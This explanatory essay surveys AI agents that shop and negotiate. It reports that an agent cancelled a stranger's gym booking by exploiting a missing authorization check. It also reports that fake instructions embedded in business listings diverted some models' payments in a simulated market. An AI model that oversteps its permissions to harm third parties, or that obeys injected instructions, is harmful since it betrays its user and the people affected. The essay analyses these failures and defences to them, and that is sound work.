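An agent can also harm people without spending anything. ABC News reported such a case at an Australian gym on 10 August 2026, according to a statement from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency (ASD, 2026). A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, which draws on BBC News, adds that it happened in April to Andrew Bird, of Melbourne, who wanted a place in a popular Pilates class. He was using Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, a program that lets people give tasks to an AI model by WhatsApp.

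The agent first found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, then asked whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tried cancelling somebody else's, and the system accepted the request. Bird asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that the agent apologised and that Bird had it write to the software's provider about the fault.

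Accounts differ on what the other person lost. Tom's Hardware says the agent threw a participant out of the class, whereas Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says it removed a stranger from the list. The agent's message, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, refers to "the person in waitlist position #1". Bird moved only from fourth to third, so the person probably lost a place on the waitlist, not in the class.

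The cancellation request was well formed and current, and as far as the reports show, it came from a genuine customer's account. But an instruction also implies that its sender is entitled to give it, and the booking system never checked this. Before cancelling the reservation, the system only had to confirm from its own records that it belonged to the user making the request. With that check in place, a model checker could easily confirm that no sequence of requests lets one customer cancel another's reservation.

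The gym had a rule about how far ahead customers could book, but the system did not enforce it where it mattered, according to a commentary in SC Media. The commentary warns of the same gap in finance, where an order limit may exist only on the customer's screen and not on the server that accepts the order.

A spending limit of zero would not have stopped the agent, because the cancellation was free. A rule checker on Bird's side could have blocked the cancellation if his rules had covered other people's bookings. But the gym could not rely on every customer to run such a checker, so the protection had to be in the booking system.

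### How unequal agents divided the money

An agent that stays within its permissions can still make a bad deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how much this depends on the model running the agent. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted items on Slack, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

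Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but participants learned this only after completing a survey. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

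Anthropic compared the same items across the markets and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, a person's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This gap is wider than the estimates for matching items, which are better evidence because the averages compare sales of different goods. Even these estimates may be too high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

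Participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because a split among 28 people must be at least 20 to 8 to be statistically significant. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales.

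A check of individual deals would have found nothing wrong with either sale of the bike, because both prices were within the buyer's budget and both agents agreed to them. The $27 difference is visible only because Anthropic ran the market more than once, which a real buyer or seller cannot do. Another purchase was unsuitable because the agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

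### How agents chose among offers

Bansal and colleagues built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which they could calculate the best possible result. In the larger version, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses. The businesses were restaurants in one set of experiments and building contractors in another, and all the data was invented. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay.

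The score for each purchase was

utility = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what the customer's need is worth, *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. *V* was twice the average price of the items requested. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $10 on average, in a restaurant with outdoor seating. The need is then worth $20. If the agent pays $9 at a suitable restaurant, the score is 11. If it pays $8 at one without outdoor seating, the score is −8, although the order is cheaper.

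GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score when they automatically received the three best-matching businesses. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, and longer lists of results lowered scores further. When the number of results rose from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, the total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from.

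Every model favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the first offer's advantage over later ones at 10 to 30 times, but the ratio was 4.5 in their mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose contractors and took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, but an agent that never waits for them can't know whether they are. In the Lisbon example, a company that offers the trip for $940 after one second would probably beat one that offers it for $850 after ten.

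The experiments also included businesses with misleading claims in their descriptions. Some businesses invented awards or customer reviews, some warned of food poisoning at competitors, and some included text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the claims, but in the restaurant market the strongest fake instructions won the dishonest business an average of 1.6 out of 3 payments. With GPT-4o and two small open models, fake instructions often diverted every payment. Invented awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

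The experiments date from 2025 and used crude claims, some in capital letters. Newer models probably resist such claims better, but that would not show that they can recognise a plausible lie. An agent that ignores all claims about awards is also hard to fool, but it can't take a real award into account. To verify an award, an agent could ask for a statement signed by the organisation that gives it. The restaurant's own signature would prove only that the restaurant made the claim.

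### Letting fixed code set the price

*A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), by Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT company Cognizant, describes a demonstration in which language-model agents can talk freely, but the prices they mention are not binding. To make a deal, both sides must go through an arbiter, an ordinary program with fixed rules.

The buyer's side creates a mandate with a private ceiling *B*, the most the buyer will pay. Code on the seller's side submits a sealed bid with a private floor *S*, the least the seller will accept. The arbiter sets *U* to *B* or the catalogue price, whichever is lower. If *S* is above *U*, there is no deal. Otherwise the arbiter chooses the price *p* that maximises

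(*U* − *p*) × (*p* − *S*)

This is the product of the two sides' gains, and it is largest halfway between *S* and *U*. In Hodjat's example, a trip has a catalogue price of $1,050, the buyer's ceiling is $1,000 and the seller's floor is $910, so the price is $955. If the buyer's ceiling were $900, below the seller's floor, there would be no deal.

This rule is easy to verify. Since *p* lies between *S* and *U*, and *U* is never more than *B*, no buyer pays more than the stated ceiling and no seller receives less than the stated floor. The price doesn't depend on which side has the better model. In Project Deal, the same limits would have produced the same price for the bike whether Opus or Haiku sold it.

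However, the rule does not give the two sides an incentive to state their limits honestly. A buyer willing to pay $1,000 can declare $920 and get the trip for $915, which is $40 less than it would pay after declaring honestly. If the buyer declares $900, both sides lose a deal that would have benefited them.

The seller can also work out the buyer's supposedly private ceiling to within a couple of cents. It knows its own floor ($910) and sees the final price ($955), so it can calculate 2 × $955 − $910 = $1,000. Hodjat acknowledges both problems.

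A halfway price also doesn't reflect competition between sellers. Suppose three sellers offer equivalent trips, with floors of $910, $820 and $800 and catalogue prices above $1,000. The arbiter would offer the buyer prices of $955, $910 and $900. If the sellers could undercut each other, the price should fall to about $820, where the second-cheapest seller drops out.

The models still choose which sellers to contact and what questions to send them, so they can miss the best seller or accept a false description. The arbiter would then calculate a correct price for the wrong trip. The formula covers only price, not quality, timing or cancellation terms. In the demonstration, the consumer approves an offer before any money moves, so a person can notice such problems. A fully automatic version would lack that protection.

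### Checking each message in a negotiation

Another approach lets the models negotiate but checks every message before the other side receives it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) designed such a checker for A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents. In a bargaining session, for example, each offer must have the next turn number, the two sides' shares of an item cannot add up to more than the whole, and nobody can change the deadline. If a message breaks a rule, the checker returns it to the sender with an error. It forwards valid messages that look like mistakes, such as an offer worse for its sender than the last one, but adds a warning.

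The test used a problem with a known best answer. Two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The first agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the second has the opposite preferences. They score 400 points in total if each takes all of the item it prefers, but 300, or 75% of the maximum, if they split both items equally.

The table gives the average percentage of the maximum in negotiations that ended in a deal, with the standard deviation in brackets. Each figure comes from 30 attempts with a small model:

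| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3 (10.2) | 75.8 (15.2) | 78.2 (8.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1 (9.3) | 83.5 (6.6) | 82.8 (5.8) |

The fixed format ensured that every negotiation ended in a deal, and the checker made Llama 3.1's results more consistent. For Llama 4 Scout, the change in consistency is small enough to be chance. The checker didn't clearly improve the average score of either model. Llama 3.1 still did little better than an equal split, which breaks no rule, because the checker can only reject invalid offers and can't propose better ones.

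A different limit appeared in a sealed-bid auction among three agents, which valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, agents do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, because a winner's own bid does not affect the price. If an agent that values the item at 90 bids 100, the only difference is that it might win against a bid of 95 and pay 5 more than the item is worth to it.

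The checker was active throughout. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1's ranged from 75 to 100 and was 90 only once. Every bid was a valid message, and the checker could not compare bids with the agents' private values. The right agent still won every time, so anyone who looked only at who won would have missed the difference.

### Why testing each agent is not enough

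The auction proof assumes that each bidder acts in its own interest, but Llama 3.1 often did not quite do so. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that a company could replace the model behind its agent and change how the agent bargains without any sign in the protocol. The new model's messages would still have the right form.

A test with a single agent can also leave out the conditions that reveal a fault. A shopping agent that tends to take the first offer seems to perform well if the test has only one seller with one suitable offer. The fault appears only when several offers arrive at different times. Similarly, the agents that did well in Magentic Marketplace with three search results did worse with 100.

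An agent's results also depend on the agents it trades with. In Project Deal, an Opus buyer paid less than a Haiku buyer for the same item, so a seller's agent tested only against Haiku would seem a better negotiator than it is. Anthropic's two all-Opus markets could not have shown the disadvantage of a weaker model. With 69 participants and two models, there are 2⁶⁹ (about 590 billion billion) ways to assign the models, and Anthropic tried a few random ones. That is enough to estimate an average effect, as Anthropic did, but not to show what would happen in every other mixture.

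For this reason, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a post introducing the simulator, argues that studying agents in isolation cannot explain market dynamics. Testing a whole simulated market is better, but the results still depend on which agents the tester includes and how they behave. The agents in Microsoft's experiments did not learn from one purchase to the next. Real sellers would soon learn that quick replies win orders, and some might start sending offers before checking that they had anything to sell.
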